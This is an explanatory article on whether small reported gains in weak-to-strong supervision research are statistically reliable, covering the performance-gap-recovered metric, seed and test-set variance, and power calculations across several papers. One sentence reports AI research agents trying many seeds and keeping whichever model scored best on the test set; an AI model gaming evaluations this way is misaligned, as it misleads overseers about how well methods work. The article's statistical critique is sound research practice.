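# How Reliable Are Small Reported Gains in Weak-to-Strong Supervision Research?

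## What a weak-to-strong experiment measures and where chance enters

Weak-to-strong supervision is a research setup in AI safety in which a more capable AI model learns a task from labels (the answers attached to training examples) that a less capable model produced. Researchers use it as a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are better than them at a task, which they expect to face but cannot yet study directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the setup at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and many papers since then have proposed training methods for it. Typically the new method beats plain training on the weak labels by a few percentage points of accuracy ("points"). A difference that small may reflect a better method, but it may also reflect a lucky training run, a lucky draw of test questions, or sometimes just extra tuning that the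 old method didn't get.

### Why a weak model replaces the human

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human rater could reliably check for safety or faithfulness to the user's instructions. This concern has since become less hypothetical, and *Trust Functions* (2026), a recent paper on the same setup, starts from the premise that language models already surpass people on some complex tasks.

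Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They chose tasks with known correct answers and withheld those answers from the large model. A direct experiment would require a superhuman model and a way to find correct answers that humans cannot supply. Their setup works with any pair of models and needs no human labellers, so experiments are quick.

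The large model will not necessarily outperform its supervisor. If it learned to reproduce the weak labels perfectly, it would reproduce their mistakes too and get the same score as its supervisor. Researchers hope that the large model can already do the task well from pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text, so that the weak labels only have to show it which ability to use.

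Burns and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in the analogy. A future model trained on much human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the errors, whereas today's large models have had no comparable practice at imitating small ones. Pretraining text also already contains human-level performance on the tasks in these experiments, while a superhuman model may never have seen superhuman performance in its training text. Both differences probably make present results better than they would be if humans were supervising a superhuman model. They affect whether a gain would carry over to superhuman systems, not whether the gain exists.

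### The three training runs

Start with a dataset whose correct answers (the ground truth) are known, for instance science questions, each paired with a proposed answer that is either right or wrong. For their language tasks Burns and colleagues turned every dataset into two-way choices of this kind and balanced the two classes, so that guessing scores 50%. They split the training examples in half and then finetuned, meaning further trained, three models:

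1. The weak supervisor is a small model that learns from the ground truth on the first half. It then labels the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as 0.8 for "correct", and some of them point the wrong way.
2. The strong student is a large model that learns from those weak labels. It does not see the ground truth in training.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model, which learns from correct labels. Its score stands for what the large model can do under perfect supervision.

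All three then answer the same test questions, and the researchers mark the answers against the ground truth. The second run is called naive finetuning when it trains the student with the ordinary loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and no further method. Researchers usually use it as the baseline, the simpler method against which they measure a gain.

Burns and colleagues condensed the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

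$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student has closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that scores below its supervisor gets a negative PGR. In the paper's image-classification experiment, an old network called AlexNet supervised a stronger vision model. The supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 60.7% and the ceiling 63.7%, so the student recovered 4.1 of 7.1 points, a PGR of about 0.58. Dividing by such a small gap magnifies any noise in the scores. PGR is still the standard measure, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used it to score its methods.

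### What naive finetuning achieved in 2023

The original experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, including commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, the student nearly always beat its supervisor. PGR exceeded 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. These PGR values are medians across datasets, and individual datasets varied a good deal.

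Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 0.4 when supervisor and student were near in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two replies people prefer, had the weakest results, with PGR usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This is a concern because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align their models.

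### Two claims that need different evidence

The weak-to-strong literature makes two claims that are easy to confuse because they appear in the same papers. One is that strong students outperform their weak supervisors. The other is that some new method improves on naive finetuning by a few points.

In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60%, a naive student 70% and the ceiling 80%. A student trained with a new method might score 72%. The claim that students outperform their supervisors rests on a lead of 10 points. Burns and colleagues also saw a lead in the same direction across almost every pairing of models they tried, which is very unlikely to be luck. The claim that the new method improves on naive training rests on 2 points, or a rise in PGR from 0.5 to 0.6. Some reported gains are much larger, including the gain from the confidence loss, an added training term that reinforces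 the student's own predictions. One can fully accept the claim about supervisors and still doubt the claim about the method. The research group EleutherAI reached roughly that position when it repeated the experiment with smaller open models. Its students reliably beat their supervisor, but none of its modifications to the training consistently helped.

### Where chance and choice enter

A comparison between the 72% method and the 70% baseline depends on which test questions the researchers drew, the seed of each of the three runs, the settings and model checkpoint they chose, and their choice of baseline. The questions and seeds vary by chance, so they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and their effects average out with more data or more runs. The researchers' choices are a bigger problem because picking the best of several results biases the score upward.

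Take the test questions first. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. They are a sample of all the questions the researchers might have asked, and a different thousand would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited repetition would give. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

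$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. At 70% correct on 1,000 questions this comes to 1.4 points. On 100 questions it is 4.6. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers an even simpler case: one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each count has a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of two questions is no reason to prefer the second model.

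If the two students in the example had taken different tests of 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.0 points. The gain would then equal one standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

But the two students took the same test, which makes their scores easier to compare. Wang likens this to school exams, where one pupil's lead over another counts for more if both sat the same paper, since a lead on different papers may only mean that one paper was easier. A paired comparison looks at each question in turn and counts only those where the students disagree, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 questions, with the new method alone right on 60 and the baseline alone right on 40.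 The lead is still 2 points, but its standard error is now only 1.0, and chance would produce such a lead about one time in twenty. A reader who has only the two accuracies cannot do this calculation, because 70% and 72% are compatible with few disagreements or many. The number of questions and runs a convincing test needs depends on the desired statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size.

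The paired calculation treats the two trained students as fixed, although retraining either one would produce a slightly different model. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order in which the model sees its examples and the starting values of any new weights (the model's adjustable numbers). Which choices are random depends on the setup. In the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, the new output layer started from existing weights, so chance mainly affected the order and division of the data. EleutherAI trained small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters, which normally start from partly random values.

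In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) finetuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they had spent weeks interpreting those effects. This was not a weak-to-strong study, and three runs are too few to show how often a low score occurs. But someone who trained the baseline with the second seed and an ineffective new method with the third would have reported a large gain.

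A weak-to-strong experiment has three random seeds, one each for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. The supervisor's seed changes the weak labels, and therefore affects every student trained on them. Giving both students the same weak labels keeps the comparison fair, but doesn't show whether the gain would persist if the supervisor were retrained with a new seed. The student's seed directly affects the student's score, while the ceiling's seed affects only PGR. OpenAI was evidently aware of some of this, because in the notes to its public code, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, it promises results qualitatively similar to the paper's "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds".

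Repeating an experiment with different seeds does not remove the error that comes from the choice of test questions. Wang points out that retraining a model and testing it on the same questions cannot show how the score would change on other questions. A mean over five seeds may have a tiny error bar even when the test set has only 200 questions.

Results also depend on settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes through the data and the quantity of weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings researchers try before they report its result, and a method with a bigger budget than its baseline has an advantage in the comparison. Burns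 and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets, which limits the problem. They acknowledge checking students against the ground truth many times while developing methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

The choice of checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training, is especially suspect because students often improve at first and then get worse as they begin to learn their supervisor's mistakes. In the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that picking the checkpoint with the best score against the ground truth raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with the final checkpoint, and by about 0.10 compared with a legitimate rule that used only weak labels. They rightly call the ground-truth rule cheating. With a gap of 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR difference of 0.10 is 2 points,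 which is the entire gain of the imaginary new method.

Researchers can also choose the seed. If the scores from ten runs of one method have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten will be about 1.5 points above their average. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) defends choosing a good seed as part of the search for a good model, which seems fair if the choice relies on separate validation questions. When two methods are compared, the comparison is fair only if seeds are chosen the same way for both. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found AI agents going further by trying many seeds, keeping whichever model did best on the test set and using it to train the next one.

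In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied these sources of chance one at a time on five ordinary machine-learning tasks, with 200 repetitions for each source within training. Resampling the data moved scores the most. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the examples and repeating the whole search for good settings each caused roughly as much as changing the initial weights. Overall, the variance was about as large as the improvements that papers on those tasks reported. The models were small and learned from correct labels, though one of the five tasks, a sentiment dataset called SST-2, is also among the 22 that Burns and colleagues used. In the Greek experiments the ranking was reversed, with retraining moving the score about twice as much as the sampling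 of questions would, so a weak-to-strong study cannot rely on error bars estimated in other settings.

The last choice is the baseline, and adding seeds or test questions won't correct a poor one. In the chess experiments, most students looked successful when compared with their supervisors. But Burns and colleagues also tested the large models on the puzzles without finetuning, and some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model had done before it received any weak labels.

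## How large the reported gains are and what PGR does to them

Most new weak-to-strong methods either clean up the weak labels or combine several weak supervisors. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) put each question to the supervisor in several wordings and trained the student on the half of the data where the answers agreed most. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter but noticed that it discarded too many hard questions, so they had the partly trained student answer those questions and added its confident answers to the training set. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a classifier to predict which questions the student can already answer and used the student's own answers as labels for those.

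*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trains several supervisors with different seeds and lets the student learn how much weight to give each. Its method, RAVEN, is designed for cases where the supervisors learned from a different kind of data than the student sees. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains supervisors one after another, each focused on what the earlier ones got wrong. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) trains one reference vector per image class in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

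The table gives each method's gain over the best competing method in the same experiment, as a range across datasets and models. For Guo and Yang, Shi and colleagues, and Agrawal and colleagues, the competitor is naive finetuning. The six papers were hand-picked rather than found through a systematic search, so they can't show how common any practice is in the field. Agrawal and colleagues and Li and colleagues reported accuracies without the matching PGRs, so the PGR gains in their rows are calculated from those accuracies. "Not stated" means the paper does not give the figure alongside its results.

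| Paper | Accuracy gain (points) | PGR gain | Test questions | Training runs | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | −5.1 to +20.4 | −0.27 to +2.70 | not stated | not stated | none |
| Shi and colleagues | +5.0 to +10.6, without one inconsistent result | +0.39 to +1.13 | 500 and 1,319 | not stated | none |
| Jeon and colleagues, text classification | +0.1 to +2.4 | +0.02 to +0.53 | not stated | 3 | standard deviations for 4 of 7 comparisons |
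| Jeon and colleagues, images | −0.3 to +5.5 | −0.01 to +0.11 | not stated | 10 | standard deviations |
| Lang and colleagues | +0.1 to +2.4 | +0.01 to +0.10 | not stated | not stated | none |
| Agrawal and colleagues | +1.0 to +3.9 | +0.07 to +0.54 | 100 to 378 on three of the tests | not stated; 3 with smaller models | standard errors with smaller models |
| Li and colleagues | −0.2 to +10.1 | −0.06 to +5.9 | thousands per dataset | 5 | none |

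None of these results comes with a significance test.

### Small gains and large ones

Most of the individual gains behind the table are below 4 points. Those of Lang and colleagues are typical. They compared their method with naive finetuning and five modified loss functions, using two supervisors on each of three datasets. Their method's lead over the best competitor was about 1 point in four of the six comparisons, 2.4 points in another, and 0.06 points in the last. Their main scores on SciQ, a set of science questions, are all multiples of 0.1, which is consistent with a test of 1,000 questions. On a test of that size, a 1-point lead amounts to ten questions.

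Their lead also depends on which dataset supplies the classifier's training questions, a choice that has little to do with the method's main idea. Lang and colleagues took these questions, which come with correct answers, from a science dataset called ARC. When they used Winogrande, a commonsense dataset, the student's score on SciQ fell from 90.6% to 89.8%, compared with 89.6% for the best competitor. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the same change put the method slightly behind the best competitor. The method leads naive finetuning by more, 2.5 to 5.4 points, but naive finetuning had no extra correct answers to learn from.

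Agrawal and colleagues report gains of 1.0 to 3.9 points for their main student, a model with 7 billion weights. Some of these gains amount to only a few questions. The college mathematics test in MMLU, a standard collection of exams, has 100 questions, so a gain of 1.0 point is one question. The gain of 1.1 points on high-school mathematics is three questions out of 270. They give the gain on another mathematics dataset as 1.17 points in the text, but it is 3.88 points by the accuracies in their paper. The 1.17 is the student's remaining gap to the ceiling.

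In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues tested 15 pairs of small models from the Pythia family on QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions about cause and effect. In a single run, the average gain was 1.9 points when they split the data at random and 1.7 when the supervisor learned from easy questions and the student from hard ones. Averaged over three runs, the gains were only 1.4 and 0.8 points. They were still positive in 28 of 30 comparisons, which is decent evidence that some gain is real. But the pairs share supervisors and test questions, so this is much weaker evidence than 30 independent comparisons would give. In nine of the 15 pairs with random splits, the baseline student scored between 50% and 52%, about what guessing would give, so it had hardly learned the task.

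A small gain can be well supported. On Amazon reviews, RAVEN scored 71.1% and its best competitor 70.0%, a lead of 1.2 points before rounding. That lead is more than eight times the standard deviation of either method across three runs (0.11 and 0.14). On wildlife photographs, RAVEN with three supervisors had a larger lead, 2.8 points, but the evidence for it is weaker. The standard deviations across ten runs were 3.5 and 3.9, which makes the lead about 1.7 standard errors. With seven supervisors, RAVEN led the competitor that also used seven by 5.6 points, or about five standard errors.

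These calculations assume independent runs, but the RAVEN runs were not quite independent. Jeon and colleagues reused supervisors to save computation, so each run with three supervisors shared two of them with the next. The true spread is probably somewhat larger than the reported one, which also leaves out the error from the choice of test questions.

The large gains in the table need a different kind of scrutiny. Guo and Yang's largest, 20.4 points, is on ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. The supervisor scored 79.0% there, the naive student only 60.5%, and the student trained on filtered labels 80.9%. The gain is surely too big to be luck, but nearly all of it comes from undoing the damage done by naive finetuning. The new student beat its supervisor by 1.9 points. Li and colleagues gained 10.1 points on infographics, where every competing method was at least 14 points below the ceiling.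 Their gains on the other five image types ranged from −0.2 to 3.8 points.

When later authors rerun earlier methods, the earlier gains often disappear. In the seven text comparisons of Jeon and colleagues, the confidence loss from the original OpenAI paper did worse than naive finetuning six times, and a 2024 variant that adjusts the strength of this loss during training did worse all seven times. In the six comparisons of Lang and colleagues, the original version beat naive finetuning four times and the variant did so twice. Authors have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, which might explain some of this. That explanation is less likely for Jeon and colleagues, who also searched for good settings for the competing methods.

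### Dividing by the gap

Suppose two students have the same supervisor and the same ceiling. Write *G* for the gap between the ceiling score and the weak score. The weak score cancels when one PGR is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{new}} - \text{PGR}_{\text{old}} = \frac{\text{new} - \text{old}}{G}$$

A gain of 2 points is therefore a PGR gain of 0.20 when *G* is 10 points and 0.40 when *G* is 5. Dividing by *G* doesn't strengthen the evidence for the gain, because it divides the standard error of the gain by *G* too. A gain of one standard error in points is still a gain of one standard error in PGR.

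Lang and colleagues' results on SciQ show this effect. Their method beat the best competitor by 1.1 points with a very weak supervisor, GPT-2, and by 1.0 point with a better one. Dividing these gains by the gaps, 28.7 and 9.6 points, gives PGR gains of 0.04 and 0.10. A reader who saw only PGR would conclude that the method helped more than twice as much with the better supervisor.

PGR can reverse the order of two gains. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, Shi and colleagues' method added 6.3 points for a Llama student and 10.6 points for a DeepSeek student. In PGR, the Llama student gained 1.13 and the DeepSeek student 0.39, because the gap that PGR divides by was about five times as wide for DeepSeek.

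The most extreme case in the sample is the photograph results from Li and colleagues. Their supervisor scored 85.10% and the ceiling was 85.34%, a gap of 0.24 points. The new method scored 85.41% and its best competitor 84.00%. The PGR is 1.3 for the new method and −4.6 for the competitor, so a lead of 1.4 percentage points in accuracy becomes a lead of 5.9 in PGR. Li and colleagues sensibly reported accuracy rather than PGR.

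Some papers make the gain look larger a second time by reporting the percentage change in PGR. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improves on the alternatives by more than 30% under distribution shift, and by 55% on images. The 55% refers to PGR, which rose from 0.10 to 0.16, while accuracy rose by about 2 points. When the baseline's PGR is close to zero, even a small increase can give an arbitrarily large percentage.

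### The standard error of a PGR

Each of the three scores in a PGR has its own error. Write *S*, *W* and *C* for the student, weak and ceiling scores, and *P* for the PGR, so that *P* = (*S* − *W*)/*G*. If the three scores are off by small amounts Δ*S*, Δ*W* and Δ*C*, the PGR is off by approximately

$$\Delta P \approx \frac{\Delta S - (1-P)\,\Delta W - P\,\Delta C}{G}$$

An extra point for the student raises PGR by 1/*G*. An extra point for the supervisor shrinks both the numerator and the denominator, with a net effect of −(1−*P*)/*G*. An extra point for the ceiling only widens the gap, which lowers PGR by *P*/*G*. If the three errors are independent, their variances (squared standard errors) add up with squared weights:

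$$\text{var}(P) \approx \frac{\text{var}(S) + (1-P)^2\,\text{var}(W) + P^2\,\text{var}(C)}{G^2}$$

Suppose each model in the earlier example, with scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, takes a separate test of 1,000 questions. The standard errors are then 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 points, and the PGR of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.09. If the gap between the lowest and highest scores were 5 points instead of 20, with the same errors on the scores, the standard error of the PGR would be 0.35.

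The weights also show which run is most worth repeating. When PGR is near 0, an error in the supervisor's score matters about as much as one in the student's, and an error in the ceiling hardly matters. When PGR is near 1, the ceiling's error matters about as much as the student's, and the supervisor's hardly matters. A ceiling run that scores low by chance is therefore a particular problem for methods that come close to the ceiling, since it raises the PGR of every method measured against it.

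In practice all three models usually take the same test. The three weights in the formula for Δ*P* are 1, −(1−*P*) and −*P*, and they add up to zero. So if the test happens to be easy and all three scores rise by the same amount, the error cancels completely. The general formula has covariance terms for this (covariance measures how far two errors move together):

$$-2(1-P)\,\text{cov}(S,W) - 2P\,\text{cov}(S,C) + 2P(1-P)\,\text{cov}(W,C)$$

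These go inside the brackets of the numerator and usually make the total smaller. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of scores reduces the standard error from 0.09 to 0.06.

Anyone who has the models' answers to the individual questions can compute the standard error of the PGR without the covariances. They score each model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, compute *s* − (1−*P*)*w* − *Pc* for each question, and divide the standard deviation of these values by *G* and by the square root of the number of questions.

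This accounts for the error from the choice of questions but not from the training runs. Retraining the supervisor also changes the student's labels, so the errors in their two scores are positively correlated here as well. Jeon and colleagues found a strong correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its student's. Measuring this part of the error requires retraining the whole chain several times and calculating a PGR for each repetition.

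The analysis so far treats the gap as nearly fixed, which is a poor approximation when *G* is not much larger than its standard error. Suppose the gap is 2 points with a standard error of 1.5. Another draw of questions could easily put it at 0.5, which would make the PGR four times as large, or at −0.5, which would also flip its sign. The distribution of possible PGR values then has such long tails that a symmetric "plus or minus" describes it badly. Fieller's interval for ratios remains valid in this situation, but it extends to infinity if the data cannot rule out a gap of zero.

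Even on a large test set, a small gap can be close to its standard error. Li and colleagues' full photograph test set has 52,041 images. Even if they used all of them, each score has a standard error of about 0.16 points. If the errors were independent, the gap of 0.24 points would have a standard error of 0.22. The actual test may have been smaller, because the paper describes setting aside a fifth of the images for testing but then names the whole set as the final test. Both scores come from the same images, which lowers the gap's standard error, but the amount can't be calculated from the printed accuracies.

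### From 0.07 to 1.21 on school mathematics

The most striking results from Shi and colleagues are on GSM8K, where Llama 3 8B Instruct, used without further training, supervised the much larger Llama 3 70B. Naive finetuning gave the student an accuracy of 75.20% and a PGR of 0.0719, while the full method gave it 81.50% and a PGR of 1.2050. In PGR terms, this 6.3-point gain is the difference between recovering almost none of the performance gap and recovering more than all of it.

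These four numbers determine the gap. Accuracy rose by 6.30 points and PGR by 1.1331, so *G* is 6.30/1.1331, or about 5.56 points. This implies a supervisor accuracy of 74.8% and a ceiling of 80.4%. As a check, an intermediate version of the method scored 80.28%, which should give a PGR of 0.986 with this gap, and the paper reports 0.9856.

With 1,319 test questions, the 6.3-point gain is nearly four standard errors, even ignoring that both students were tested on the same questions. The gain is therefore sizeable in accuracy alone, without converting it to PGR. Shi and colleagues call 1.21 a peak, the best result across several settings of the filter, so it is probably somewhat too high.

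The PGRs are much less certain. The baseline's PGR is 0.07 and the method's is 1.21, with standard errors of 0.29 and 0.31 if the errors are independent. Naive finetuning therefore appears to fail, but its true PGR could be 0.3. The method's excess over 1 is equally uncertain, since it corresponds to a lead of 1.1 points over a ceiling whose standard error is also 1.1. A PGR above 1 is possible because the ceiling is only the score that one training run with correct labels reached.

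The same check reveals a problem on MATH, a harder test, where the paper used 500 questions. In the text, the Llama student's accuracy rises from 18.2% to 35.2% and its PGR from 0.3617 to 1.2128, which implies a gap of 20 points. But between the intermediate version and the full method, PGR rose by 0.0851 while accuracy rose from 34.4% to 35.2%, which implies a gap of only 9.4 points. (Elsewhere the paper gives the intermediate score as 34.0%.) The smaller gap is probably right, because the three PGRs match 17/47, 53/47 and 57/47, and 47 questions out of 500 are 9.4 points. In that case the naive student scored 27.2% rather than 18.2%, and the gain was 8 points instead of 17. The DeepSeek student's results are consistent on both tests.

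### Negative and undefined values

Guo and Yang's 2024 results show what happens when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. In one of their experiments on GSM8K, Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B. The supervisor scored 11.6%, the naive student 9.2% and the ceiling 12.6%. The student fell 2.4 points below its supervisor, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 1.0 point, so the PGR was −2.43. Filtering the labels raised the student's score by 1.3 points and its PGR by 1.37. Even on the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.3 points if the errors were independent, which is larger than the gap itself.

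On ETHICS, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, naive finetuning left the same student 18.5 points below that supervisor, a PGR of −2.44. So a small shortfall on one dataset and a large one on another have almost the same PGR.

Guo and Yang left the PGR blank for two further combinations because the supervisor scored higher than the ceiling. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the Mistral supervisor scored 89.4% and the Llama ceiling 89.1%. The formula gives meaningless values in this case. The naive student scored 86.6% and would get a PGR of +9.3. The student trained on filtered labels scored 90.0%, more than both the supervisor and the ceiling, and would get −2.

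Leaving such cells blank is right, but it distorts any average of the rest. When the supervisor and ceiling are about equally good, which one scores higher is largely a matter of chance. The experiment drops out of the average if the supervisor scores higher, but stays in with an enormous positive or negative PGR if the ceiling scores slightly higher. This distorts medians, which the original OpenAI paper used, much less than means.

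### What to report beside PGR

PGR is still useful for its original purpose, measuring how much of the student's ability weak supervision brings out. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this, because a student at 70% has done well if the ceiling is 72% and badly if it is 95%. PGR also puts tasks of different difficulty on one scale, so researchers can study how the recovered share changes as student models get larger. Both uses need a gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that is several times larger than its standard error.

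PGR ranks two methods exactly as accuracy does when they share a dataset, supervisor and ceiling. The natural main result is then the difference in accuracy points between the new method and the best competitor, with an error bar that accounts for both methods being tested on the same questions. Next to any PGR, a paper should report the weak, student and ceiling scores, the number of test questions, and how many times each of the three models was retrained. An interval for the PGR is easy to compute by resampling the test questions many times and recalculating all three scores each time. If the gap between the weak and ceiling scores is close to zero or negative in some resamples, it is better to report only the accuracies.

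Jeon and colleagues come closest to this standard, reporting all three scores and the spread across runs for most of their experiments. Li and colleagues trained with five seeds but reported only the averages, though they could have shown the spread without any more training. The most useful addition would be a file of which questions each model got right, so that readers could make the paired comparison themselves.

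## How large an experiment must be to detect a gain of a few points

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gain that an experiment has a good chance of finding, and researchers can calculate it before running the experiment. By convention, this means an 80% chance of detecting the gain (80% power), using a test with a 5% chance of a false positive when the two methods are equally good. The minimum detectable effect depends on both the number of test questions and the number of training runs, which need separate calculations. The formulas come from statistical papers that did not study weak-to-strong methods. They apply to any pair of trained models, but their inputs vary by setting.

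### Test questions

Suppose two students answer the same *n* questions. The discordance rate *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right. Only those questions affect the paired comparison, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(*d*/*n*). A lead is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that large, half of all experiments would still fall short of the line by bad luck. For 80% of them to clear it, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

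$$\text{minimum detectable effect} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With *d* = 0.15, a test of 1,000 questions can detect a gain of about 3.4 points. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 2,900 questions, and detecting 1 point takes about 11,800, because halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed.

In the earlier example, the two students disagreed on 100 of 1,000 questions, and a lead of 2 points was just significant. That experiment's minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points, so if the true gain were 2 points, a repeat with 1,000 new questions would reach significance only about half the time.

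In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues do the same calculation by simulation. They use McNemar's test, the standard test for two classifiers on the same questions, which checks whether the disagreements split more unevenly than chance would explain. The researcher assumes a true gain and an agreement rate, which together determine how often only the new model is right and how often only the old one is. A program then draws thousands of simulated test sets, runs McNemar's test on each and counts the significant results. For a 2-point gain and 90% agreement, the power was about 25% with 500 questions and nearly 80% with 2,000. With 500 questions, the test would have had enough power to detect a 4-point gain at the same agreement rate, or a 2-point gain between models that agreed on 97.5% of the questions.

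Card and colleagues also applied the method to GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. The test set for SST-2, a sentiment dataset, has 1,821 questions, and the minimum detectable effect against the best model of 2020 was 1.0 point. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.6 points on it. Some larger tests could detect the average claimed improvement. On MNLI, which has nearly 10,000 questions, that average was about 1 point and the minimum detectable effect was 0.7. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power.

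The SST-2 figure is low because the best models there were right 97% of the time, and two such models can disagree on at most 6% of questions. Weak-to-strong students are usually less accurate and have more room to disagree. The papers compared in the previous section don't report discordance rates, but Wang offers a rule of thumb from more than 100,000 pairs of language models. For two models of similar accuracy *p*, the variance of the difference on a single question is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), and with right-or-wrong marking that variance almost equals *d*. The rule gives 0.21 at 70% accuracy, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%. Two students that share a pretrained model and a set of weak labels may well agree more often than Wang's pairs did, which would make smaller gains detectable with the same number of questions. Near chance level, however, the rule underestimates disagreement. Two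 students that guess on two-way questions disagree on half of them, and 1,000 questions can then detect only gains of at least 6.3 points.

By this rule, the smallest gain that Lang and colleagues' comparison on SciQ could detect was about 2.7 points, given scores near 90% and apparently 1,000 questions. Their lead over the best competitor was 1.0 point, which an experiment of that size could detect only if the two students disagreed on about a dozen questions in total. Shi and colleagues used the GSM8K test, which has 1,319 questions and could detect a gain of about 3.2 points, well below the 6.3 they reported for the Llama student. Agrawal and colleagues gained one point on 100 college mathematics questions, where the smallest detectable gain is about 11 points at *d* = 0.15. Khan and K S (2026) similarly warn in *PolyRoute* that their benchmark of 322 customer-support messages cannot separate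 the top systems when they differ by less than about 4 points.

These comparisons set the reported gain against the sensitivity of the test. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the reported gain itself, because the result only restates the p-value. A power calculation needs a plausible gain from outside the experiment. The discordance rate is easier to estimate. Among 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, Card and colleagues found that two models' agreement on validation questions predicted their agreement on test questions almost perfectly.

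All of this assumes the questions are independent, and some are not. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error for a single model's score was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Researchers who turn one exam question into several right-or-wrong items should expect some of the same effect.

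### Repeated answers to the same question

A language model that writes out its answer may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller's sample-size formula separates this from the choice of questions:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

*δ* is the gain to detect, and the two *z* values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before. *ω*² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' average scores on the same question. Each *σ*² term measures how much a model's score on one question varies between attempts, and *K* is the number of attempts per question. With one attempt per model and right-or-wrong marking, the bracket nearly equals *d* and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

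In Miller's first example, *ω*² is 1/9 and the answers do not vary. Detecting a 3-point gain then takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The second example has 198 questions, and *σ*² is 1/6 for both models. Going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More attempts help little, since even an unlimited number would only lower it to 6.6.

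*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) shows that repeated attempts are not interchangeable with additional problems. In the study, 16 models each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Treating a model's 495 results as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

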